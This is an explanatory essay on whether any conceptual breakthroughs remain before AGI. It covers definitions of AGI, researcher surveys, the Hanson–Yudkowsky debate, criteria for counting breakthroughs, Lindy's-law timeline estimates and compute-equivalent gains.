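# Conceptual breakthroughs on the way to AGI, and whether one prototype could show that none remain

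## The claim that no conceptual breakthroughs remain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches capable humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about how much they still need to discover before anyone can build one. Some think current methods will produce AGI once companies apply them at a large enough scale. Some think it will take one or two more major ideas. Others think it will take many, and doubt that current methods are the right starting point.

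Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict text, and then usually to follow instructions and solve problems. Training adjusts the numbers little by little to reduce the network's errors on a large set of examples. This takes a huge amount of arithmetic, and a system's compute is the number of operations used to train or run it. Scaling means improving a system by adding compute, data or size while keeping its basic method. A conceptual breakthrough, by contrast, is a new idea about how to build intelligent systems, without which more compute, data and engineering would not reach AGI within a realistic budget.

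### The sufficiency claim and its parameters

People who think that no breakthroughs remain are committed to the claim that known ideas, available resources and ordinary engineering are enough to build AGI. This claim depends on three things that people rarely specify: a definition of AGI (D), the set of ideas that count as known (K), and a budget of compute, data and time (B). The full claim is that engineers can build a system that meets D, using only ideas from K, within B. A more demanding D can only make the claim harder to satisfy, while a larger K or B can only make it easier.

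Suppose a company scales today's LLMs until one of them does any written task better than most professionals, provided the task fits into a single session. The model does not learn on the job, so after a year at a firm, all it has retained is in its notes. If D requires high performance on set tasks, this model is AGI and the sufficiency claim is true. If D requires everything a good employee does, including improving in the role over time, the same model is not AGI and the claim is false. Now suppose someone has also published a method that gives small networks the missing ability, called continual learning, which is the ability to keep learning from experience after deployment without losing earlier skills. If K includes that method, the remaining work is engineering and the claim may be true after all, unless scaling the method to full size would exceed B.

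Real definitions of AGI differ about as much as the two in the example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The cost limit means that this definition includes part of the budget. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, requires only that a system do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

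Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of target. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the gap arises because automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines. But Sarma and colleagues note that framing alone can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays fixed.

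The stock of known ideas is also hard to define. In *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), AI Impacts defined "current methods" as techniques already known, with no "qualitatively new ideas", and conceded that this was not precise. Which ideas count as known also depends on the year. In 2022 Reed and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that an agent capable of a large number of tasks could come from "scaling data, compute and parameters". By 2026 the standard recipe had more components. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists pretraining a large base model, post-training it on instructions and problems, test-time scaling (letting the model compute for longer before it answers) and scaffolding (software that supplies the model with tools and memory). The 2022 prediction can be considered on course if these additions are ordinary engineering, but it left something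 out if test-time scaling is a new idea.

The same ambiguity affects *Position* (2026), a paper that quotes Reed and colleagues to disagree with them. It rejects the view that scaling a monolithic model is enough and favours agentic systems, which act over many steps and often coordinate several models and tools. Whether such a system contains a missing idea or only arranges old ones well depends on where one draws the boundary of K.

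An unlimited budget would make the claim trivial, since blindly trying one program after another would eventually turn up an intelligent one. Realistic budgets have foreseeable limits, including on data. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that LLMs will use up high-quality public text written by humans between 2026 and 2032. They leave open whether AI-generated text can fully replace it. If it cannot, developers may run short of data before they run short of money.

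### How opinion divides

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society based in the United States, surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Sceptics quote this figure more than any other.

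That large majority comes from a mostly academic group. Universities were the main employer for 67% of respondents, and corporate research for 19%, so the survey probably included few of the people who build the largest models. About a fifth of respondents were students, and 53% came from North America. Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on embodied AI (systems with a physical body). The 76% may therefore be based on considerably fewer than 475 answers.

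The question's wording matters more than the sample. Press reports such as Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* treated the result as a verdict on LLMs, but "current AI approaches" covers much more than LLMs. The question was also only about scaling those approaches. A respondent who thinks that AGI needs a new combination of known ideas should also call scaling unlikely to succeed, without believing that any idea is missing. Many respondents may have held this view. AAAI reports that 61.8% of participants thought at least half of the techniques for human-level reasoning would need to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic, and symbolic AI goes back to the 1950s. The panel of researchers behind the report listed as an open question whether AGI-level reasoning requires breakthroughs beyond both LLMs and symbolic methods.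 According to the report's chapter on embodied AI, the field may have "some (or most?) of the building blocks". The 76% is therefore clear evidence that respondents doubted scaling alone would succeed, but much weaker evidence that they rejected the sufficiency claim.

The Decoder's article *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the shortcomings that the panel identified: long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory for past episodes, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise the report, gave Live Science a more basic objection. Current methods train large feedforward circuits, in which information passes from input to output without looping back. Russell argues that circuits represent certain concepts so inefficiently that they have to become enormous,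 in effect glorified lookup tables, which is why they need vast amounts of data and still have gaps. As evidence, he notes that ordinary human players can beat Go programs rated as superhuman.

Russell also said that gains since GPT-4 had been incremental and expensive, but later results count against this. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic questions, Sarma and colleagues record a rise from about 8% for OpenAI's o1 to 37% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that between April 20 and May 8, 2026, the length of software task that the best model completes with 80% reliability rose from 1.5 hours of a human expert's time to just over three. The objection about circuits does not depend on a slowdown, though rapid progress makes it harder to see where the limit would lie.

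Experts have previously misjudged which ideas would matter. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence and let respondents tick several. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%. Fewer respondents chose the ingredients of today's LLMs: artificial neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%). Methods "currently completely unknown" drew 32.5%, and a separate option for methods known to at least one investigator drew 23.7%. Later surveys could usefully have kept that distinction.

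The closest newer surveys cover other topics. O'Donovan and colleagues collected 4,260 usable responses from AI researchers in the summer of 2024, mainly about risks, benefits and worries. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about dates in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a median year of 2050. These dates reveal little about whether ideas are missing, because a forecaster could choose 2050 expecting either known methods to spread slowly through every occupation or a long wait for a breakthrough.

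Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, guessed in a TED talk that superintelligence would come after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". The transformer, introduced by Google scientists in 2017, is the network design on which current LLMs are based. Superintelligence means AI that substantially exceeds human ability in virtually every domain. This is a higher bar than AGI, so if AGI comes first, Yudkowsky's guess implies that it also needs at most two such breakthroughs. The claim that no conceptual breakthroughs remain before AGI is true if the number is zero, but may be false if it is one or two.

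Sarma and colleagues, who had LLMs draft most of their text under human direction, call this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. They divide it into two questions. The first is whether scaling laws will continue to hold at the largest scales. These laws are measured regularities in which each doubling of compute or data improves an LLM's performance by the same fraction. The second is whether the abilities gained through scaling ever add up to general intelligence, since prediction error could keep falling as expected without that happening.

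Sarma and colleagues call the optimists "scaling maximalists". This group expects AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s and thinks better algorithms will help only a little compared with more compute. Their example is Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, whom Fortune (2025) quoted as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". The opposing camp, the "paradigm shift advocates", accepts neural networks as a foundation but thinks them insufficient alone. Its members range from researchers who want a few targeted improvements and expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s to critics who expect radical departures and AGI after 2050. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would not reach human-level AI. He proposes a system that learns abstract representations of the world by observing it, whereas an LLM learns to predict the next piece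 of text. Sarma and colleagues also describe economic sceptics, whose doubts are mainly about how fast AGI would change the economy.

By Amodei's reasoning, scaling could lead to AGI even if an idea is missing. AI systems that are good at programming and research help to produce the next generation, so scaled-up models might find the idea. The sufficiency claim would then be strictly false, since AGI would have needed a new idea, but that idea would not have had to come from a human. Some sceptics deny that models could do this. In the strong version of their view set out by Sarma and colleagues, current systems cannot reliably make the conceptual leaps that would produce their successors. *From AGI to ASI* raises a related possibility, that training on human concepts leaves a system unable to form new ones from raw data.

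To settle the matter, Sarma and colleagues would look at whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle unfamiliar tasks, causal inference and long, multi-step problems. Higher benchmark scores would not be enough, because both sides expect them. They add that nobody yet has a good way to tell real generalisation from very sophisticated interpolation between training examples.

### Why the number of missing ideas matters

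If every necessary idea is in hand, AGI should arrive incrementally. Models would progress from doing an intern's work to a junior programmer's, then a senior programmer's, and eventually to leading a research project. This might take only months or weeks inside one company, but each step would resemble the last. The work would also be hard to hide, because training on the required scale takes data centres, chips and a lot of money. A government that wanted to slow or license it would therefore have something to inspect.

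If one idea is still missing, perhaps a way for a deployed model to rework its own concepts based on experience, scaling would keep making LLMs superhuman in some respects, such as breadth of knowledge and speed, but they would remain unable to carry open-ended research from start to finish. Once a researcher added the missing idea to a model that already had everything else, the first AGI would start with an encyclopedic memory and a working speed that no human can match. It could go from a useful tool to something more capable than any person within days. Regulators would have little to watch, because the decisive step would be an insight rather than a building project. How long that insight would take to find is a separate question.

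The usual reply is that new ideas tend to arrive in weak first versions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were arguably the largest publicly known advance of their period, but progress still looked fairly continuous. OpenAI reportedly had a prototype by November 2023, well before it released o1. Earlier papers had also introduced self-attention, the transformer's core mechanism, by which a network weighs each part of a text against the others. Companies try new methods on small models first, which spreads out the gains, but they start their largest training runs only occasionally, which makes the gains more sudden. One participant in the online debate over Yudkowsky's guess gave about a 10% chance that a big algorithmic breakthrough would take AI from well below "very powerful" to that level within about a month. The same person gave around 40%, with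 a good deal of uncertainty, to a milder case in which very powerful AI emerges during a short period of faster progress caused by methods less than a year old.

This makes a sudden jump less likely, but even a weak first version of the missing idea would be added to a model that already had superhuman knowledge and speed. If the result could do something impressive that no earlier model could, its developers would be tempted to scale it up at once, and much of the hardware would already exist. The chance of such a jump may also change over time. If growth in compute spending slows around the end of the decade, scaling would bring slower progress, experiments would become harder to afford, and a larger share of the remaining progress would have to come from new ideas. The last step to AGI might then come from either an idea or more compute, depending on which arrived first.

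## What makes an advance a conceptual breakthrough, and how breakthroughs are counted

Checking Yudkowsky's guess that superintelligence is at most two transformer-sized breakthroughs away requires knowing what counts as a breakthrough. Writers on AI use at least five criteria. An advance may count because the idea was new, nothing else would have worked within the budget, it gave machines a new kind of ability, it improved people's understanding of intelligence, or the field changed course after it. The sufficiency claim depends on necessity, since an idea is missing only if AGI stays out of reach without it. But people who count past breakthroughs to predict the next one usually go by influence, which produces a different list.

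Breakthroughs are also easy to confuse with scaling, engineering or a change of research paradigm. Engineering makes a known idea work more efficiently or reliably. Jack Morris's Freethink article *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a 2022 method from Stanford that helps language models use memory more efficiently. A change of research paradigm is a shift in what most of a field works on, and it can happen without a new idea. Neural networks took over image recognition after one called AlexNet won a competition in 2012. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn argues in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) that no particular algorithm was the main reason for this success. AlexNet's designers wrote it to run on graphics chips, so they could train a far bigger network in about a week.

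### Four advances and how they work

Almost all neural networks learn by backpropagation. A network's error depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and training it requires knowing which way to move each one. Finding this out by nudging one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take a billion extra runs for each small adjustment to a network with a billion weights. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus, reusing the results from each layer. A single backward pass gives the direction for every weight and takes about as much computation as running the network forward once.

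The transformer computes three lists of numbers for each word in a text: a query, a key and a value. To compute a word's new representation, it compares that word's query with every word's key and uses the resulting scores to decide how much of each word's value to include. This operation, called self-attention, is written softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Most earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning that they processed a text one step at a time. Information from a word 500 places back had to be preserved through 500 steps, which chips could not process in parallel, whereas self-attention links any two words directly.

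In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a system on human feedback. They showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. If it gives two clips total rewards of r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^r₁/(e^r₁ + e^r₂), so people should prefer a clip with a total one point higher about 73% of the time. The system then used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward, to earn as much predicted reward as it could.

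Reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning needs no human judge. A language model writes out its reasoning on a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the chains that reach correct answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and have used it to train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

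### Novelty

All four advances had forerunners. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Jürgen Schmidhuber's history of the field, traces efficient backpropagation to a 1970 master's thesis by Seppo Linnainmaa, which included computer code but did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks in 1981, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularized it in 1986. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces the essence of the idea back further, to control theory from around 1960. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) calls automatic differentiation, the general technique that includes backpropagation, "perhaps one of the most rediscovered ideas in the scientific literature".

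In a 2018 interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton confirmed that many people had invented backpropagation before his own 1986 paper. The paper added evidence that a network trained this way develops useful internal representations of its subject, which interested psychologists first and AI researchers later.

The transformer's history is shorter but similar. *Neural Language Generation* (2020) credits the first use of self-attention to a 2016 machine-reading system, which added it to a recurrent network. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues list several earlier successes with self-attention. Their new step was to remove recurrence and rely entirely on attention to turn one sequence into another. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that others had already tried learning a reward from human preferences,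 and name scaling it up as their key contribution. Earlier experiments had used small worlds or simple movements with four degrees of freedom, whereas theirs used Atari games and robots with dozens. Freethink dates the reinforcement learning methods behind reasoning models to 1992.

A strict novelty test would therefore date most of the breakthroughs behind LLMs to decades before the first LLM. This gives some support to the sufficiency claim, since whatever AGI still needs may also be in an old thesis. But an idea can be known long before anyone knows it is needed. A researcher who had read Linnainmaa in 1970, for example, could not have known that the method would one day train chatbots.

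### Necessity

Backpropagation passes the necessity test most easily, because the obvious alternative takes a billion times more computation for a network with a billion weights. It was rediscovered repeatedly, which shows that no single discoverer was necessary. If Linnainmaa had written a different thesis, someone else would probably have discovered it only a few years later.

The transformer is harder to judge. Morris suggests that without it, researchers might have settled for recurrent networks or state-space models, which also process sequences. One team spent about a year adjusting a state-space model until it performed about as well as the original transformer trained on the same data. James Betker, who trained generative models at OpenAI, claimed more generally that nearly every model with enough weights and training time converges to the same point when trained on the same dataset,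 which would mean that architecture affects only efficiency.

But whether an advance is necessary depends on the training budget, and "enough training time" may exceed it. Vaswani and colleagues' smaller transformer scored 27.3 on English-to-German translation, slightly above the 26.4 of the best earlier combination of models, which had taken about 23 times as many operations to train. That ratio comes from one translation task in 2017 and may not carry over to modern LLMs. The state-space team also had the transformer's performance as a target, which researchers in a world without transformers would have lacked. The transformer was probably replaceable in the long run, but without it the first good chatbots could have been much more expensive or several years late.

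There is a good case that human feedback is necessary for tasks that people can judge but cannot specify. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which they could not see how to write a reward by hand. Having a person reward every action directly would have been impractical, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. AGI might not need this method, though, because some of its goals could come from other sources, such as demonstrations or automatic checks.

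### A new kind of ability

The backflip is also a clear case of a new ability, and so are the representations that the 1986 networks learned. The transformer paper mostly reported better scores with less training compute, and the abilities that made transformers famous appeared later, as researchers scaled them up.

RLVR is the most disputed case. Researchers examine it with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In 2025 Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR. According to the summary in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), training often helped when k was small, but the original model often did better when k was large. This suggests that the original model was already capable of the reasoning and that training made it produce that reasoning more reliably. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement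 Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a formal argument that RLVR algorithms have nothing to reinforce if the original model never produces a correct answer.

Choosing better can be hard to distinguish from gaining an ability. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a model gets each right half the time. The model completes the proof about once in 1,000 tries, so it would almost always succeed in a test that allowed 5,000. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model finds the proof on the first try 60% of the time, and one could fairly call this better selection. If the proof had 40 steps instead, the untrained model would succeed about once in a trillion tries and the trained one about once in eight. Nobody could have found the longer proof by sampling the untrained model, even though training only made the individual steps more reliable.

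*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that RLVR builds complex reasoning paths out of sub-tasks that a model can already solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that the standard method gets no signal from problems the model never solves, but argues that presenting problems in a good order can extend the model's abilities.

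Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were statistically indistinguishable from zero early in training and then grew steadily. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the distribution of outputs but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both results could be correct, because they concern different features. The survey describes a consensus that RLVR mostly improves selection where the model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. That edge matters most for the sufficiency claim, because repeated small extensions could eventually add up to a large one.

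### Understanding and influence

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) describes a "conceptual AGI" view, on which humanity will first make AGI by combining a set of "significant ideas" about intelligence. The examples are gradient descent (repeatedly adjusting a system's weights in the direction that reduces error), search, recombination, probability distributions, universal computation and world-optimization. On this view, such ideas depend largely on a few exceptional thinkers, and many have to come in order because people need one insight before they can see the next. Benson-Tilsen also sets a higher bar for AGI than human-level performance on tasks. The system must affect the world as humanity has, by working out how to work things out.

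This view is compatible with the sufficiency claim, since humanity might already have all the significant ideas. Benson-Tilsen thinks, though without great confidence, that some are still missing, and is sceptical of lists that name one last ingredient. The argument about LLMs is that their concepts are partial and, unlike human concepts, do not change to fit new contexts. If an LLM can do a task once thought to require general intelligence, people should conclude partly that LLMs are more general than they expected and partly that the task requires less generality than they thought.

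Of the four cases, backpropagation best meets this criterion because it made gradient descent practical for large networks. "Attention Is All You Need" justifies the transformer by the amount of computation per layer, how much of it can run in parallel, and how far signals must travel through the network between words. These are mainly facts about efficient learning on available hardware. The formula used to model choices in learning from human feedback comes from a 1952 statistical model. Researchers still disagree about what RLVR does.

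A common objection, based on Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", is that understanding and ideas hardly matter. The lesson is that general methods that exploit growing compute have repeatedly beaten attempts to build in human knowledge. Benson-Tilsen replies that somebody still had to invent the general methods. That is true of past methods such as backpropagation and self-attention, but it does not show that more such methods are needed, or that their inventors will have to understand intelligence any better than the inventors of the transformer did.

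Historical influence is the easiest criterion to apply but the least useful for prediction. All four advances meet it, but their influence is clear only in hindsight and depended on much besides the ideas themselves. Morris points out that each let developers learn from a new source of data at scale: AlexNet from labelled images, transformers from the web, human feedback from people's judgements, and reasoning models from automatic checkers. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* suggests that cultivating good datasets could speed up breakthroughs tenfold compared with work on algorithms alone. If so, a history of influential ideas may mainly record when new sources of data became usable.

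| Criterion | Backpropagation | Transformer | Human feedback | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New idea | Not by 1986 | Partly | Mostly a scaled-up version | Mostly old methods |
| Necessary within the budget | Very probably | Disputed | For some tasks | Unclear |
| New kind of ability | Yes | Only later, with scale | Yes | Disputed |
| Better understanding of intelligence | Yes | Little | Little | Little so far |
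| Historical influence | Large | Large | Large | Large |

Someone who counts influential advances as breakthroughs would find four here, while someone who counts only necessary ones might find just one. So if both expect "two more" breakthroughs, they are predicting different things.

### The problem of grain

Even people who agree on a criterion for breakthroughs can disagree about where one ends and another begins. People usually count the transformer as one breakthrough, but Vaswani and colleagues built it from nine or ten ideas. They replaced recurrence with self-attention, ran several attention operations side by side, and added a signal that marks each word's position. They divided the attention scores by √d because large scores would otherwise leave the network with almost no gradient to learn from. They also borrowed residual connections, layer normalisation, dropout, label smoothing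 and the Adam optimiser from earlier work. Some of these ideas mattered much less than others. For example, two ways of encoding position gave nearly identical results.

Other authors count in much larger units. Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, argues in *There's Only One Idea In AI* that a single paper written in 1995 could have advanced the field by decades, by explaining how to build deep networks whose training signal does not fade from layer to layer. Morris counts four breakthroughs behind LLMs, starting with deep networks. Issawiki's *List of breakthroughs plausibly needed for AGI* suggests estimating the number from an encyclopedia of cognitive science and the work of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of causation, but gives no estimate.

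One way to make the count less arbitrary is to treat parts as a single breakthrough if they produce the gain only together. Self-attention and the removal of recurrence would then count as one, because the gain in parallel training depends on both. Dropout would count separately, since it also helps other networks. Another way is to stop counting and measure each idea's compute-equivalent gain, which gives larger ideas more weight.

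### A few deep insights or many small ones

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued since the 1990s about how big the insights behind AI progress are, and whether one team with a powerful insight could suddenly leave everyone else behind. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, Hanson proposed a test. If half a dozen big ideas accounted for most of AI's progress, someone could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at programming AI as an expert. Hanson considered this plainly false and concluded that the experts must have accumulated many little insights over the years. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that general relativity is one big insight, even though its core fits into two sentences about curved space-time and takes years to understand.

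The reply shows that the test fails, because an idea that can be stated briefly may still take a long time to master. But it does not show that AI resembles general relativity. The core of the transformer also fits on a page, and a reader who understood every line would still be far from able to train a leading LLM.

By the time of his 2008 debate with Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture, meaning general knowledge of how to learn, and that "architecture is mostly about deep insights". His model example was Bayes nets, which represent how causes make their effects more or less probable. Hanson thought most of a mind's power came from its content, the many particular things it knows. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had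 the key insights years before others and meant to use his tools to build better tools, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson added that most of the value of innovation in general comes from many small improvements. He also argued that veteran AI researchers usually recognise a new architecture as a rearrangement of old ones, and that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods with more computation. Yudkowsky disagreed, partly because he took the many known errors in human reasoning as a sign that much better designs remain undiscovered. Hanson answered that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and resource use, so the errors don't necessarily mean that an insight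 is missing.

Later events favoured Hanson on some points and Yudkowsky on others. Hanson had thought well of Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, which achieved far less than LLMs. Yudkowsky had dismissed it from the start. But Yudkowsky had also guessed that a human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop computer, and the progress of the following decade depended on enormous growth in compute. The amount used in training doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020. 1a3orn gives Hanson a slight advantage overall.

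People disagreed about the number of insights even with the history available. 1a3orn leaned towards Hanson's view and cited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3. A commenter on the post disagreed, and expected someone to match GPT-4 within a few years using very simple code and at most two real insights beyond GPT-3. The commenter's reason was that the first system to reach a new level often contains clumsy workarounds that later versions drop. Both could be right if building a system for the first time takes many small discoveries but explaining it afterwards takes only a few.

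LLMs also suggest that Hanson and Yudkowsky were wrong to treat architecture and content as alternatives. An LLM needs a vast amount of content, as Hanson expected, but it acquires that content through a general learning method that can be described briefly. So there could be few deep insights even if most of the work and money goes into other things. AI Impacts reports that Hanson might change his view if he saw examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance.

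### From a count to a date

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AGI need not be far away even if it requires a new paradigm. He lists the landmark advances that led to modern LLMs as neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, human feedback and chatbots in 2022, and chains of reasoning in 2024. He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things that have lasted for some time will last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so by this rule the next advance of its size should take about nine more years.

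The rule follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the gap between the last advance and the next. If T years have passed since the last advance, the chance of waiting more than t further years is T/(T + t). With T = 9, the chance of waiting more than nine further years is 9/18, or a half, and the chance of waiting more than three is 9/12. A forecast of "about nine years" leaves out most of the uncertainty, since the advance has a one-in-four chance of coming within three years and a one-in-four chance of taking more than 27. Long waits are likely enough that the average wait is infinite.

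The choice of T depends directly on grain. Every item on Alexander's list gives a different forecast:

| Most recent advance of the required size | T in 2026 | Median wait | One-in-four chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 2 years | 8 months | 71% |
| Human feedback and chatbots (2022) | 4 years | 4 years | 16 months | 56% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 9 years | 3 years | 36% |
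| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 16 years | 5 years | 24% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 59 years | 20 years | 8% |

The choice of criterion also changes the date of an advance. Human feedback dates from 2022 if judged by its effect on chatbots, from 2017 if judged by Christiano and colleagues' experiments, and from 2012 or earlier if judged by the basic idea. The median wait for something comparable is then four, nine or fourteen years, respectively. Most entries on Alexander's list are recent, and it leaves out backpropagation. Advances may have become more frequent, or people may remember recent ones in more detail.

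More than one idea may be missing, and if each depends on the one before, the waits add up. Suppose each idea takes five years to find on average, with the same chance of discovery in every year of searching. The chance of finishing within five years is 63% if one idea is missing, 26% if two are and 8% if three are. In general, for n ideas with an average wait of m years each, the chance of finishing within t years equals the probability that a Poisson variable with mean t/m is at least n.

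Splitting one idea into smaller ones changes this calculation even if the average total wait stays the same. A single idea with an average wait of five years has an 18% chance of arriving within one year. Ten ideas in sequence, each with an average wait of six months, also take five years on average, but the chance of completing them all within one year is about 1 in 20,000. A sudden arrival of AGI is therefore far more plausible on Yudkowsky's picture of a few deep insights than on Hanson's. A forecaster who raises the count from one to ten but keeps the five-year wait for each makes a different mistake, because this increases the average total wait from five years to fifty.

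Alexander's rule also extends to several ideas. If ideas arrive at the same unknown rate, and the only evidence about that rate is the T years since the last one, the chance that n ideas arrive within t years is (t/(T + t))ⁿ. For T = 9, two transformer-sized ideas have a 25% chance of arriving within nine years, and the median wait is about 22 years, compared with nine for one idea. Alexander's conclusion that AGI could still come around 2030 therefore depends heavily on needing only one new paradigm.

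Benson-Tilsen's forecast allows for uncertainty about how many ideas are needed. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a suitable model might mix the distributions for different numbers of sequential ideas, then adjust for how many people do original research. In 2023, Benson-Tilsen gave rough probabilities, with many warnings, of 3–10% for AGI in the next 10 to 15 years and another 40–45% in the 45 years after that, with a median around 2075. These estimates are for the more demanding kind of AGI and predate the first reasoning models.

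### What could change the pace

All these calculations count a year of research today the same as a year in the past. Alexander thinks this makes his estimate too slow, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate. If research effort doubles every five years and ideas arrive in proportion to effort, the nine years since the transformer amount to only about five years of work at today's level, and the median wait for the next such idea falls from nine years to just under four.

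That assumes new researchers contribute as much as earlier ones. Benson-Tilsen doubts this, because many of them think alike and work on scaling, applying or varying existing ideas. Extra people also do little to speed up a sequence of insights in which each depends on the one before. They help more when several missing ideas are independent. If three teams each search for a different idea at the same time, and each idea takes five years to find on average, the chance of finding all three within five years is 25%, compared with 8% if the ideas have to be found in order.

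The remaining ideas may also be harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easiest ones first. Alexander replies that in most fields growth in the number of researchers roughly cancels this effect, so advances arrive at a steady rate. If so, a forecaster can't also use that growth to shorten the forecast, unless AI is growing faster than other fields have. Alexander thinks it is, and that growth will speed up further once AI systems contribute to research. How much they help depends on which task limits progress. Systems that run experiments quickly would shorten the search for ideas that people can test by trial and error, but might do little to produce the kind of insight Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

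Alexander's last argument gives a reason to doubt his own formula. AI companies have little reason to risk money on a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving with scale. If scaling stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried the proposals they already had. The timing of the next paradigm would then depend on when scaling stops working, so the nine years since the transformer would be a poor guide to it. Because those proposals are already known, success with one could also support the sufficiency claim, even though everyone would call it a new paradigm.

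## Measuring a new idea by the computing power it saves

The number of breakthroughs depends on what counts as one and how finely they are divided, so researchers often measure how much compute an idea saves instead. An idea's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer without it would have to increase compute to get the same improvement. If a model trained with a new method on 10^20 operations performs as well as one trained with the old method on 4 × 10^20, the new method has a gain of 4. This measure puts very different ideas on one scale and relates them to the compute budget in the sufficiency claim. A gain of 4 makes a training run cheaper, while a gain of a billion could make an otherwise impossible project affordable.

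### Reading the gain off two curves

To estimate a gain, researchers train a series of models of increasing size with each method and plot error against compute. For language models the error is usually the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. The error above this minimum, called the reducible error, tends to fall as a power of compute, k × C^−α, where C is compute, k is a constant and −α is the scaling exponent. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. The gain is the horizontal distance between the two methods' lines. To calculate it, researchers pick a level of error, find the compute each method needs to reach it, and divide one figure by the other.

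The vertical distance can make a large gain look small. If the exponent is −0.05, halving the reducible error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. If a new method cuts that error by 7% at the same compute, the old method would need about four times the compute to match it.

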